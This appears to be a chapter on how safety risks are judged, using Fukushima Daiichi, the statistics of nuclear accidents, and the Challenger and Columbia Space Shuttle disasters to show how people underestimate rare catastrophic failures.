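Weinberg expected experience to settle how often reactor cores melt. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for between 10,000 and 15,000 reactor-years, and two more accidents had followed the one at Three Mile Island. In April 1986 operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, lost control of the chain reaction in a reactor that had no containment vessel, and a very large amount of radioactivity escaped. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's Pacific coast, and the cores of three reactors melted. Western engineers could dismiss Chernobyl as the product of a design they did not use, but the Fukushima reactors closely resembled those at Peach Bottom, one of the two plants in the Reactor Safety Study.

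### Estimating the wave

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran Fukushima Daiichi, originally designed the plant for a tsunami 3.1 metres high. About 180 experts from 42 countries later examined the accident for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes nuclear power and sets safety standards for it. According to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), TEPCO based the height on the tsunami from the 1960 Chilean earthquake, as observed at a port in the same prefecture. TEPCO had no record of a tsunami at the site or of earthquakes in the area offshore, and it took this lack of data as support for the figure.

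A few centuries of records can easily miss the largest earthquake a fault can produce. Engineers elsewhere commonly allowed for this by adding a margin to the largest recorded earthquake and assuming it would strike at the closest point to the plant. The designers of Fukushima's first two units relied mainly on regional records and added no such margin.

| Date | Basis | Height |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | Chilean tsunami of 1960, as observed nearby | 3.1 m |
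| In place by 2011 | Tsunami that the seawalls could hold back | 5.5 m |
| 2009 | Standard Japanese method, with new seabed and tide data | 6.1 m |
| 2007–2009 | TEPCO's trial calculation for a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Fukushima | About 15 m |
| 11 March 2011 | The actual wave, after a magnitude 9.0 earthquake | 14–15 m |

The 6.1-metre estimate came from a method the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published in 2002. The method assumed that no earthquake along the Japan Trench, the deep fault zone offshore, would generate a tsunami directly opposite the plant. Better data on tides and the seabed could not correct that assumption. When TEPCO's engineers replaced it with a model from a government earthquake research body, the calculated wave height rose to about 15 metres, enough to flood the main buildings.

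TEPCO acted on the lower figure by raising the motors of some cooling pumps. It responded to the higher one by asking the civil engineers to review the competing models, and the review was still going on in March 2011. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), did not press TEPCO to act faster. In TEPCO's defence, Japanese seismologists had not agreed that such earthquakes could happen off Fukushima, and the industry had not accepted the model used in the trial calculation. But the possibility that the model was right was reason enough to protect the generators against the 15-metre wave. The IAEA concluded that an operator who receives a worse estimate should take interim precautions while checking it.

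### One flood and thirteen generators

The plant withstood the earthquake well. The ground shook harder than the designers had expected, but the three running reactors shut down automatically, and the emergency diesel generators started when the grid failed. The first tsunami wave arrived about 40 minutes after the earthquake, and the seawalls held it back. The second wave went over them about ten minutes later.

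Fukushima Daiichi had 13 emergency generators for its six reactors. If each failed to start once in 100 attempts, and the failures were independent, all 13 would fail together once in 10^26 attempts. But a single tsunami disabled 12 of them. Ten needed cooling water from pumps on the shoreline, which the wave wrecked. The other three were air-cooled, and two of those apparently survived the flood undamaged but could not deliver power because the water had ruined their electrical switchgear in a basement. Only the third, at Unit 6, kept working. Adding more generators that relied on the same pumps and switchgear would not have helped.

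The water also reached the batteries, or their panels and connections, at Units 1, 2 and 4. Engineers had counted on the batteries to run the instruments and controls for eight hours if all other power failed. Within about 15 minutes, the operators of Units 1 and 2 could no longer read the pressure or water level in their reactors.

Operators at Unit 1 had just switched off a cooling system, as their procedures required, to stop the reactor from cooling too quickly. Without power, they could not tell which of the system's valves were open, and they never got it working again. The core was damaged within four or five hours. Unit 2 had a steam-driven pump designed to run for at least four hours, and it ran for about 68, though nobody could control it. Unit 3 had battery power for about two days, and its core began to melt after 43 hours.

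Crews prepared fire engines to pump water into the reactors, but the pumps could not overcome full reactor pressure, and the valves that would have lowered it needed electricity and compressed air. All three containments eventually failed. Hydrogen from Unit 3 drifted through a shared ventilation system into the Unit 4 building and exploded there, even though Unit 4's reactor held no fuel.

The surviving generator is good evidence that safety measures help. It was cooled by air instead of seawater and stood higher than the others, so the flood did not disable it. TEPCO had connected Units 5 and 6 nearly a decade earlier, and workers used the connection to share the generator's power and keep both reactors safe. Four other nuclear plants along the coast also shut down safely. Backups that differed in design and location did much more good than a large number of similar ones.

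TEPCO's analysts had done probabilistic risk assessments since the early 1990s. They studied one reactor at a time, as analysts in other countries did, and left out flooding as a common cause of failure. In 1991 a corroded pipe at Unit 1 had leaked into the room that held its emergency power system. A storm surge flooded two reactors at Le Blayais in France in 1999, and the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami flooded seawater pumps at a plant near Madras. The analysts could therefore have known about this type of accident without any advance in seismology.

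### The belief that plants were safe

Yukiya Amano, the head of the IAEA, blamed a widespread assumption in Japan that its plants were so safe that an accident on this scale was "simply unthinkable". His experts found that this assumption had affected regulation as well as TEPCO. In 2007 an IAEA team visiting Japan had found no legal requirement to consider accidents worse than those in the design, because officials thought preventive measures had made the plants safe enough. The team suggested changing this, but no change followed. The ten-yearly reviews of each plant did not have to include a reassessment of earthquakes and floods. Officials sometimes left rules unchanged, and operators sometimes did not hold complex emergency drills, for fear that the public would conclude that the plants were unsafe.

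The drills are the clearest evidence for the complacency objection. The authorities had told the public that a severe accident would not happen, and visibly preparing for one would have contradicted them. Their claim that the risk was negligible therefore weakened the measures that would have limited the harm from an accident. Amano also warned that some of these faults existed outside Japan.

The Japanese parliament set up its own inquiry, led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician and former president of the country's Science Council. In 2012 the inquiry called the accident "profoundly manmade" and said that people could and should have foreseen and prevented it. It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power.

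Collusion differs from complacency because a manager who postpones a seawall to save money may fully understand the danger. The missing drills fit the IAEA's explanation, complacency, better, but the response to the 15-metre calculation that TEPCO's own engineers had produced fits the parliamentary inquiry's explanation, collusion, at least as well. Each would have made the other more likely, because people who believe an accident is impossible have little reason to resist a request for delay.

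### Predicted and observed accidents

One accident cannot show whether risk assessments are too optimistic in general. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, compared the assessments' predictions with the whole history of nuclear power. Assessments of light-water reactors, the most common kind, usually put the frequency of core damage between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 reactor-years, and that of a large early release of radioactivity about ten times lower. The researchers used the most pessimistic figures for their comparison, once in 10,000 reactor-years for core damage and once in 100,000 for a large release.

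At those rates, 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years should have produced 1 to 1.5 cases of core damage and 0.1 to 0.15 large releases of radioactivity. In fact, there had been three or five cases of core damage and two or four large releases, depending on whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three. Three Mile Island counts only as core damage because little radioactivity got out.

The Poisson distribution gives the probability of such counts if accidents happen independently and at a constant average rate. When the expected number is λ, the probability of exactly k accidents is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!. If one case of core damage is expected, the chance of three or more is 1 − e^(−1) × (1 + 1 + 1/2), or about 8 per cent. The table gives the results for 10,000 and 15,000 reactor-years, with and without Chernobyl.

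| What is counted | Observed | Chance of at least that many | Observed without Chernobyl | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage, Fukushima as one | 3 | 8–19% | 2 | 26–44% |
| Core damage, Fukushima as three | 5 | 0.4–1.9% | 4 | 1.9–6.6% |
| Large release, Fukushima as one | 2 | 0.5–1.0% | 1 | 10–14% |
| Large release, Fukushima as three | 4 | 4–19 in a million | 3 | 0.02–0.05% |

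Counting the three Fukushima reactors separately produces the most dramatic results, but the formula assumes independent accidents, and a single wave caused all three. Counted once, Fukushima leaves the record of core damage compatible with one in 10,000, while the record of large releases is still hard to reconcile with one in 100,000. Without Chernobyl, neither result would surprise a statistician. (These figures keep the reactor-years of Chernobyl's type in the total, but there were few of them.)

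Chernobyl can reasonably be left out of this test because the predictions concern light-water reactors, and Chernobyl had a different design and no containment vessel. But it belongs in a history of claims that the risk is negligible. In February 1986 the magazine *Soviet Life* quoted Ukraine's minister of power, Vitali Sklyarov, as putting the odds of a meltdown at one in 10,000 years.

The test also favours the industry because many plants claim core-damage frequencies nearer one in 100,000. If that had been true of all the reactors in operation, the chance of two or more cases of core damage would have been 1 per cent at most, even with Chernobyl excluded and Fukushima counted once. The record of the reactors that have run is therefore compatible with the pessimistic end of the range but not with the optimistic end. Newer designs may be better, but they have not run for long enough to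 show it.

Sornette and colleagues also made their comparison just after an accident, when the record looked its worst. More than 400 reactors have since run for about 15 years without another meltdown, adding roughly 6,000 reactor-years. Including them raises the chance of at least three cases of core damage to between 22 and 35 per cent, assuming a rate of one in 10,000 reactor-years. The chance of at least two large releases, assuming a rate of one in 100,000, rises only to between 1 and 2 per cent. If Chernobyl is left out, the chance of at least one large release rises to between 15 and 19 per cent. Sornette and colleagues warned that so few accidents cannot support broad conclusions.

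### Why the largest accidents dominate the cost

Smaller accidents provide more data. Benjamin Sovacool, an energy researcher, searched archives, newspapers and wire reports for nuclear accidents that killed someone or caused more than $50,000 of damage, and found 99 between 1952 and 2009. In this collection, the probability that a loss is at least S is proportional to S^(−0.7), so losses at least ten times as large are only about five times (10^0.7) rarer.

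Suppose 625 accidents each cost more than $1 million. About 125 of them will cost more than $10 million, 25 more than $100 million, five more than $1 billion and one more than $10 billion.

| Cost of each accident | Number of accidents | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|
| $1–10 million | 500 | $1.5 billion |
| $10–100 million | 100 | $2.9 billion |
| $100 million–$1 billion | 20 | $5.8 billion |
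| $1–10 billion | 4 | $11.5 billion |
| Over $10 billion | 1 | Even odds of more than $27 billion |

Each row contains a fifth as many accidents as the one above it, but each accident costs ten times as much, so the total cost doubles. The largest accident will probably cost more than the other 624 combined.

With an exponent below 1, the average loss is mathematically infinite. Real losses must have an upper limit, because the world contains a finite amount of property. But until accidents have come close to that limit, the average cost of past accidents will tend to understate the true average, and it will jump whenever an accident exceeds all earlier ones. A long period without a large accident is therefore poor evidence that nuclear accidents cost little on average.

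Sornette and colleagues compared the losses in Sovacool's collection with the curve predicted by the Reactor Safety Study, which later assessments had broadly confirmed. The curve falls steeply beyond $1 billion, and they concluded that it understates the frequency of accidents above that size by a factor of about 100. Some of this gap may arise because Sovacool's collection covers several kinds of nuclear facility and counts lost production, while the curve describes accidents at power reactors.

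### A model of cascading failures

Sornette and colleagues offered a simple model of how small errors in an assessment could produce such a large gap. An accident starts with some initial damage and, at each stage, has a probability β of continuing to another. Each new stage does Λ times as much damage as the one before. If Λ is above 1, the tail of the loss distribution follows a power law with exponent |ln β| / ln Λ.

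The risk assessors' curve fits a β of about 0.90 and a Λ of about 1.05, while the actual losses fit about 0.95 and 1.10. The first pair gives an exponent of about 2.2, so that a loss ten times larger is nearly 150 times rarer. The second gives about 0.5, so that it is only three or four times rarer. (The direct estimate from the losses was 0.7, and the fitted values are rounded.)

The researchers describe the difference in each parameter as just 5 per cent. That understates the effect, because raising β from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the chance that an accident stops at any given stage. Under the assessors' values, about one accident in 190 gets through 50 stages, ending with some 220 times its initial damage. Under the values fitted to the losses, one in 13 does, ending with nearly 1,300 times.

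The model shows that the frequency of very large accidents is highly sensitive to what happens in the middle of an accident, where engineers have the least data, but it does not identify the mistake in any particular assessment. Nobody can identify 50 stages in a real reactor accident, and nobody would install a safety barrier that failed nine times out of ten. Many other processes can produce a power law, so a good fit is weak evidence that accidents develop this way.

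### Did safety improve?

The accident rate fell after Chernobyl. Sornette and colleagues estimated the reduction at roughly 70 per cent and thought new safety measures were the most likely cause. Their yearly counts show a smaller drop, from 3.6 accidents a year between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl to a little over two afterwards, though more reactors were running by then. They found no significant change in the shape of the tail of the distribution of accident sizes, meaning that an accident, once started, was as likely as before to become very large. They concluded that the industry had improved prevention but made little progress with mitigation.

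This supports part of the defenders' case and part of the critics'. If the accident rate falls by half and the tail keeps its shape, the expected loss also falls by half, which is a real benefit. But the largest accidents still account for most of the remaining expected loss. The evidence that the tail kept its shape is also limited, because the researchers split 99 accidents into three periods and could easily have missed a real change in groups that small.

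Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, repeated the analysis with 174 accidents and reached a different answer. Losses followed clearly different patterns before and after 1980. The median loss among accidents costing at least $20 million fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the tail of the distribution became heavier, with an exponent of about 0.55. They found no further change after Chernobyl. Fukushima alone accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the total cost of the 174 accidents.

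They raised the possibility that better safety measures had suppressed small accidents but led to occasional extreme ones. This would be a serious objection to such measures, but the data do not show that preventing small accidents made large ones more likely. They also point out that companies probably began reporting more small accidents after Three Mile Island, which alone would lower the median. The heavier tail is estimated from 59 accidents since 1980, and Chernobyl and Fukushima strongly influence its shape.

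For accidents costing at least $20 million, Wheatley and colleagues estimated a current rate of 0.002 to 0.003 per plant per year, or about one a year worldwide. They estimated a 50% chance of another accident as costly as Three Mile Island within 10 years, one as costly as Chernobyl within 27 and one as costly as Fukushima within 50. The 10-year period ended in 2025 without such a reactor accident, which is only weak evidence against a forecast of 50%. With 400 reactors, a 50% chance over 50 years corresponds to one accident as costly as Fukushima in about 29,000 reactor-years. That rate is only three or four times the highest frequency that assessors give for a large release, so on this measure the two sides differ by much less than the factor of 100.

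Wheatley and colleagues also argue that the worst accidents are "dragon kings", events too large to fit even a heavy-tailed distribution because some additional mechanism makes them run out of control. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) supports this with statistical tests on both costs and radiation releases. If one accident accounts for 60 per cent of the total cost, an ordinary power law would need an exponent of about 0.4, lower than the estimate from the rest of the data. But with a tail this heavy, the largest accident's share varies widely by chance, so it is not strong evidence on its own. The radiation data are better evidence because they are a separate measurement and also show the largest releases as distinct from the others.

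### Criticism of the accident data

All these results depend on how Sovacool and his colleagues compiled the list of accidents and estimated their costs. They relied on published sources, including press reports and newspaper articles in English, so they probably missed small accidents in countries that publish little. The list also includes accidents at mines, in transport and at fuel factories. To combine deaths with financial losses, they valued each death at $6 million.

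The total cost of each accident includes evacuation, clean-up, lost production, fines and court claims. A government that orders a larger evacuation or a stricter clean-up therefore raises the cost of the same release of radioactivity. This matters most for Fukushima, which dominates the combined cost of all the accidents. In 2012 Sornette and colleagues called the collection a best effort that was not reliable enough to support policy recommendations.

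Wheatley and colleagues report how specialists in risk assessment respond to this comparison. The specialists say that most assessments cover only normal operation or failures that start inside the plant, so comparing them with accidents of every kind shows a gap that the analysts never denied. They consider the method sound but think it needs wider use. This is a fair defence of the analysts at TEPCO, who did not claim to have studied tsunamis. It is a much weaker defence of officials who used such figures to tell the public that reactors were safe, because people living near a plant face the risk from every cause.

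The industry also argues that it learns from accidents. After Three Mile Island, operators got full simulators of their own control rooms, and after Fukushima, designers worked on removing heat for long periods without mains or generator power. On this view, each accident happened to a type of plant that has since been changed, and pooling the accidents treats old faults as if nobody had corrected them. Wheatley and colleagues respond that insurers face the same problem, since their customers also learn from losses, and still find stable patterns. However, insurers usually have far more claims to study than there are reactor accidents. The sociologist John Downer similarly contrasts reactors with airliners, which accumulate enough service experience for engineers to find and remove their hidden faults.

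### Deaths per unit of energy

Defenders of nuclear power often respond to its accident record by comparing its death rate with those of other energy sources. Hannah Ritchie, of the research site Our World in Data, estimates that nuclear power has caused about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, including those from Chernobyl and Fukushima. She puts gas at 2.8 and coal at 24.6, mostly because of air pollution. Wind and solar power are about as safe as nuclear, so nuclear's safety advantage is only over fossil fuels.

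Ritchie counts fewer than 500 deaths from Chernobyl, while a group of United Nations agencies estimated in 2005 that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people might eventually die from it. On either estimate, nuclear power has killed far fewer people per unit of electricity than fossil fuels. The world's reactors have generated roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so nuclear power would need to have killed about 280,000 people to match the death rate of gas and nearly 2.5 million to match that of coal.

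The heavy tail does not overturn the comparison either, at least for accidents of the sizes analysts have considered. The worst cases in the assessments that Sornette and colleagues reviewed involve about 100,000 eventual cancer deaths. Adding one such accident to the record would raise nuclear power's death rate to about one per terawatt-hour, still well below that of gas. The most expensive accidents are also not always the deadliest. Fukushima was by far the most expensive on Wheatley and colleagues' list, but the radiation caused no early deaths, and most of the deaths in Ritchie's count came from the stress and disruption of the evacuation.

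This is a strong argument for preferring reactors to coal, but it does not show that a meltdown is too unlikely to consider. In Lundgren and Stefánsson's terms, a country that chooses nuclear power on these grounds accepts the risk of a meltdown rather than ignoring it. It would still have good reason to move its emergency generators above flood level.

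## The Space Shuttle: how success wore down caution

By 2011 the nuclear industry had more than 10,000 reactor-years of experience, and people still disagreed about what that record proved. NASA, the American space agency, had a much shorter record with the Space Shuttle. It had flown 24 missions and brought every crew home before it launched Challenger on 28 January 1986. Hot gas leaked through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters, and the vehicle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

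President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew near one in 100 per flight, while managers put it near one in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

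### Where the two figures came from

The engineers' figure was close to the record of other rockets. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about one in 25. Some of those flights were early tries of new designs, so Feynman thought one in 50 was fairer for mature rockets. Special care over parts and inspection might bring the failure rate below one in 100, but probably not to one in 1,000. The Shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk of a booster failure.

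NASA officials replied that these rockets had carried no people. In a February 1985 document on the danger of launching a plutonium power supply, they wrote that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and that crewed programmes relied on engineering judgement instead of numerical probabilities. Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. NASA had tried numerical risk analysis during the Apollo Moon programme. According to *NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle*, it abandoned the method because the results were unacceptably pessimistic, and then designed the Shuttle without it.

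The engineers also disagreed among themselves about the chance of failure per mission for the three liquid-fuelled main engines alone. Those at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, estimated one in 10,000. Those at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the engines and boosters, estimated one in 300. An independent consultant estimated one or two in 100, and NASA's managers again said one in 100,000.

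Feynman made his own rough estimate of the engines' risk. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 times in the first half and three in the second. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so his estimate works out to at least one surprise per engine every 500 missions, not counting known faults that engineers had not fixed.

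Outside analysts had also warned of a high risk before the accident. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) plots two early estimates of the chance of losing a crew. Wiggins put it between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, and Weatherwax put it at one in 35.

### What 24 safe flights could show

If the risk of losing the shuttle is p on each flight, the chance of 24 safe flights is (1 − p)^24, and the chance that the first loss comes on the 25th flight is p × (1 − p)^24.

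| Risk per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights | Chance of a first loss on flight 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 0.80% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% | 0.79% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | 0.001% |

The 24 successes were only 1.27 times as likely under the managers' figure as under the other one. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should have raised their confidence in the managers' figure from 50 to 56 per cent. By the 3/n rule, the record was compatible with a risk as high as one in eight. The record would have favoured the managers' figure by a factor of 20 after about 300 flights without a loss, but the Shuttle flew only 135 times in its 30 years.

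The loss of Challenger on flight 25 was much stronger evidence than the successful flights before it. The full record was nearly 800 times as likely under the engineers' estimate of the risk as under management's. But a risk of one in 10 would have made a first loss on flight 25 almost exactly as likely as the engineers' estimate did, so the record could not distinguish between the two.

These calculations use only one fact about each flight, whether the crew came home. Feynman pointed out that if the risk was not tiny, flights would also have problems and near failures long before a disaster. NASA had plenty of this evidence because it recovered the boosters from the sea after almost every flight and took them apart.

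### The damaged seals

Each booster was a stack of steel cases. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint, and putty was supposed to keep the hot gas from reaching them. Morton Thiokol based the design on the Air Force's Titan rockets, which had only one O-ring per joint. When NASA chose the company to build the boosters in 1973, the selection officials praised the double ring for increasing reliability.

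The second ring was a weaker backup than it seemed. In a 1977 pressure test, the joint bent open where Thiokol's engineers had expected it to close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". According to the Rogers Commission's *An Accident Rooted in History*, managers at Marshall did not accept until 1982 that the bending disabled the second ring once the pressure reached 40 per cent of its maximum. The pressure that the first ring had to hold also disabled its backup, which is a common-cause failure. NASA removed the joint from its list of redundant parts that December, then approved a waiver so that the Shuttle could keep flying. More than two years later, Thiokol's briefings still described the second ring as redundant.

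The O-rings were not designed to withstand hot gas, but they began to burn on the second flight. The Rogers Commission's *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems* traces the damage and how reviewers described it before later launches. The damage occurred both in the joints between cases, called field joints, and where the nozzle joined the booster.

| Flight | Deepest erosion of a first ring | What the reviews made of it |
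|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 0.053 inches, field joint | Not discussed before the next flight |
| 41-B, February 1984 | 0.040, field joint | "Acceptable" erosion |
| 41-C, April 1984 | 0.034, nozzle | Left out of the top-level review |
| 41-D, August 1984 | 0.046, nozzle; first soot behind a ring | "Allowable" erosion |
| 51-C, January 1985 | 0.038, field joint; worst gas leakage so far | "Acceptable risk" |
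| 51-D, April 1985 | 0.068, nozzle | No mention found in any review |
| 51-B, April 1985 | 0.171, nozzle; second ring also eroded | "Closed" |
| 51-G, June 1985 | 0.023, nozzle | No mention found in any review |
| 51-I, August 1985 | 0.064, nozzle | "Within experience base" |
| 61-A, October 1985 | 0.075, nozzle | "Within previously accepted experience" |
| 61-B, November 1985 | 0.039, nozzle | "No 61-B flight anomalies" |
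| 61-C, January 1986 | 0.011, nozzle | "No 61-C flight anomalies" |

Engineers found erosion of the booster's sealing rings after 12 of the 24 flights, including 11 of the last 15. In March 1984 reviewers heard that the "maximum possible" erosion was 0.090 inches. They accepted that much erosion because a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had sealed in a test at three times the booster's pressure. Thirteen months later, flight 51-B came back with erosion nearly twice the supposed maximum. Gas had passed the first ring and burned into the second.

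That flight alone was hard to reconcile with the managers' figure of one in 100,000. The first ring had failed at least once in 24 flights. For the total risk to be as low as the managers claimed, the second ring could fail in no more than about one in 4,200 of the cases where the first ring failed. In the only such case anyone had observed, the gas had damaged the second ring.

Marshall blamed the leak check that technicians carried out before launch and pointed to a higher test pressure as the remedy. The check may have caught badly seated rings, but it also blew holes in the putty that shielded them, and hot gas could reach the rings through these holes. A U.S. House of Representatives inquiry found that the holes had become much more common when NASA raised the test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch.

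Officials also took comfort from how little of the ring had eroded. On 51-C the erosion went only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring had failed in an experiment, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a new bridge with a beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge has no safety factor, because its designers meant the beam not to crack at all. NASA had a mathematical model of the erosion, but the measurements used to build it ranged from half to twice what it predicted.

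In the managers' favour, erosion in the field joints, the type of joint that failed on Challenger, had not been getting worse. The deepest erosion dated from 1981. The difference in January 1986 was the temperature. Flight 51-C had been the coldest launch until then, with the rings at about 53 degrees Fahrenheit, and Thiokol's engineers had concluded afterwards that cold made damage more likely. The night before the Challenger launch, with much colder weather forecast, they warned that the rings might not seal. *Power to Explore*, NASA's own history of Marshall, recounts that Thiokol executives and Marshall managers rejected the calls for a delay.

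### Breaking rules or following them

After 51-B, NASA imposed a launch constraint, a formal ban on flying until somebody resolved the problem. AmericaSpace's *Missed Warnings* (2014) quotes the Rogers Commission's finding that Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, had imposed the constraints and regularly waived them. This looked to the commission like managers overriding their own safeguards.

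The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996). She had expected to find misconduct and studied the three most controversial decisions in depth. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her as saying that the apparent violations turned out to be "completely in accordance with NASA rules". A waiver was a formal procedure with its own paperwork, and she thought the commissioners had misunderstood the language NASA's staff used.

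Vaughan called this pattern the normalisation of deviance. Engineers found damage that the design did not allow for, analysed it, and either made a repair or found a reason to accept it. The next flight returned safely, which seemed to confirm the analysis. The engineers then judged new damage against what they had already accepted, so slightly worse damage no longer looked like a departure. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* adds that when the engineers warned about the cold, they lacked the data to persuade managers that a launch was unsafe. By then the managers needed proof that a launch was dangerous, although a readiness review was supposed to establish that it was safe.

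Vaughan and Feynman disagree more about the people than about the process. Feynman compared accepting the erosion to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little reassurance about the next. Vaughan replied that nobody was playing Russian roulette, because engineers had analysed the damage each time. Her account better explains why conscientious people approved the flights. It is also more worrying, because NASA could have enforced rules that managers were breaking, but enforcement does not help when the rules themselves allow damage on past flights to set the limit for later ones.

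Vaughan's account fits some of the record less well. The commission found no review that mentioned the damage on 51-D and 51-G, so reviewers did not merely reinterpret it. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary from an American health agency, notes that Vaughan also blamed knowledge being scattered and kept within separate parts of the organisation. That could explain the omissions without any intent to deceive, but a rule is a weak safeguard if it lets a burned seal go unmentioned.

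Feynman found a similar drift in the main engines, which had nothing to do with Challenger's loss. NASA had begun with an aviation rule that required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the time it wanted to certify. When cracks appeared in turbine blades, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, officials made that time the limit. This abandoned the factor of two and allowed blades to run for as long as it had taken one to crack. Officials then proposed counting only a complete fracture as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

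### Foam strikes and Columbia

NASA redesigned the booster joints and resumed flights in 1988. On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank during the launch of Columbia and hit the left wing. On 1 February, as the shuttle returned through the atmosphere, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the vehicle broke up. All seven crew members died.

In 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported a history much like that of the O-rings. NASA's specifications said that the tank must not shed debris that could hit the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew. Debris damaged tiles on the first flight. Investigators found foam loss on more than 80 per cent of the 79 missions with usable pictures. Engineers at first treated such strikes as a threat to the flight, but after years of safe returns they treated them mainly as repair work between missions.

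The foam that hit Columbia came from a ramp near the front of the tank. The board found that foam had come off this area on six earlier flights, all of which ended safely. Six safe flights are weak evidence that losing foam was safe, since they are compatible with nearly a 40 per cent chance of disaster each time. On the most recent of the six, in October 2002, the foam dented part of a booster. Managers decided not to class this as an in-flight anomaly, a classification that would have required them to resolve the problem before flying again. At the review for the next flight, they accepted that the tank was safe to fly with no new concerns.

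While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The board found that managers had in effect required the engineers to prove that the shuttle was in danger, just as on the eve of the Challenger launch. In a later test, investigators fired a similar piece of foam at a wing panel, and it made a hole about 16 inches across.

In both cases, NASA judged the shuttle safe because nothing worse had happened yet. But NASA had investigated Challenger exhaustively and changed its safety organisation afterwards, so ignorance of the pattern cannot explain why it recurred within 17 years.

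### The risk in hindsight

Near the end of the programme, NASA calculated how dangerous the earlier flights had been. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied the final risk model to the vehicle as it was at various dates, using what engineers had learned since. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) gives the assessment's figures as one in 12 for the first flight and one in 90 for STS-133, the third from last. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011), which relays a press account, gives an average risk of one in nine for the first nine flights and one in 10 for the next 16. The first four flights had ejection seats, which may be why the risk for the first flight was slightly lower than the average for the first nine.

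If these estimates are right, even the engineers underestimated the risk by a factor of about ten. With a one in 10 risk on each flight, NASA should have expected to lose two or three shuttles in the first 25 flights, though the chance of losing no more than one was about 27 per cent.

Hamlin found that the risk hardly changed over those 25 flights. It fell in steps, mostly after disasters, because safe flights did not lead anyone to fix the main dangers. Engineers often assume instead that a new vehicle becomes steadily safer as they find and fix its faults. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the Shuttle's risk fell by about 40 per cent after Challenger and about 35 per cent after Columbia. Between the two disasters, it rose by about 80 per cent when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam and more debris began hitting the orbiter, although the ramp that shed the piece that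 struck Columbia still used the older foam.

Benjamin and colleagues also estimated what a detailed probabilistic risk assessment would have shown just before Challenger, without knowledge of the two accidents to come. They concluded that the true risk was about five times higher. If the true risk was one in 10, the assessment would have put it at about one in 50, which is still 2,000 times the managers' estimate.

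After the Challenger accident, the official risk figures were more believable, but they grew more optimistic during the years of success. The Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* reported that immediately after Challenger, a contractor put the chance of an accident at one in 78. In the mid-1990s, after counting improvements to the boosters and orbiter, the same firm put it at one in 248. Some of the improvement was real, but neither the contractor nor NASA recognised how much risk came from foam.

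*2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, put the risk of losing a Shuttle at one in 85 per flight, with a range from one in 59 to one in 123. The analysts thought this agreed well with the actual record of two losses in 129 flights, or one in 65. The agreement is weak support for their estimate, because that record is compatible with any rate from about one in 18 to one in 530, and they knew about both accidents when they built the model. By its last flight in 2011, the Shuttle had lost two vehicles in 135 flights. The chance of at least two losses in that many flights would be 39 per cent if the risk per flight were one in 100, and less than one in a million if it were one in 100,000.

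### How people learn from near misses

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested the psychology behind this pattern in a 2008 paper on near misses. They asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the project manager of a space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the scenario, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a lucky escape as after a success, and much lower after a failure.

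In further experiments, participants operated an imaginary Mars rover and had to choose between driving on through a likely dust storm and stopping to wait. Those who learned that earlier rovers had come through such storms unharmed chose to drive on more often and felt less at risk. Surviving a danger is some evidence that it is smaller than people feared, so part of this response could be reasonable. Dillon and Tinsley considered that explanation and concluded that it did not account for their results. Still, the choices were hypothetical, with no crew, budget or launch date at stake. The experiments show that people can mistake luck for safety even without pressure from managers, but not how much this mattered at NASA.

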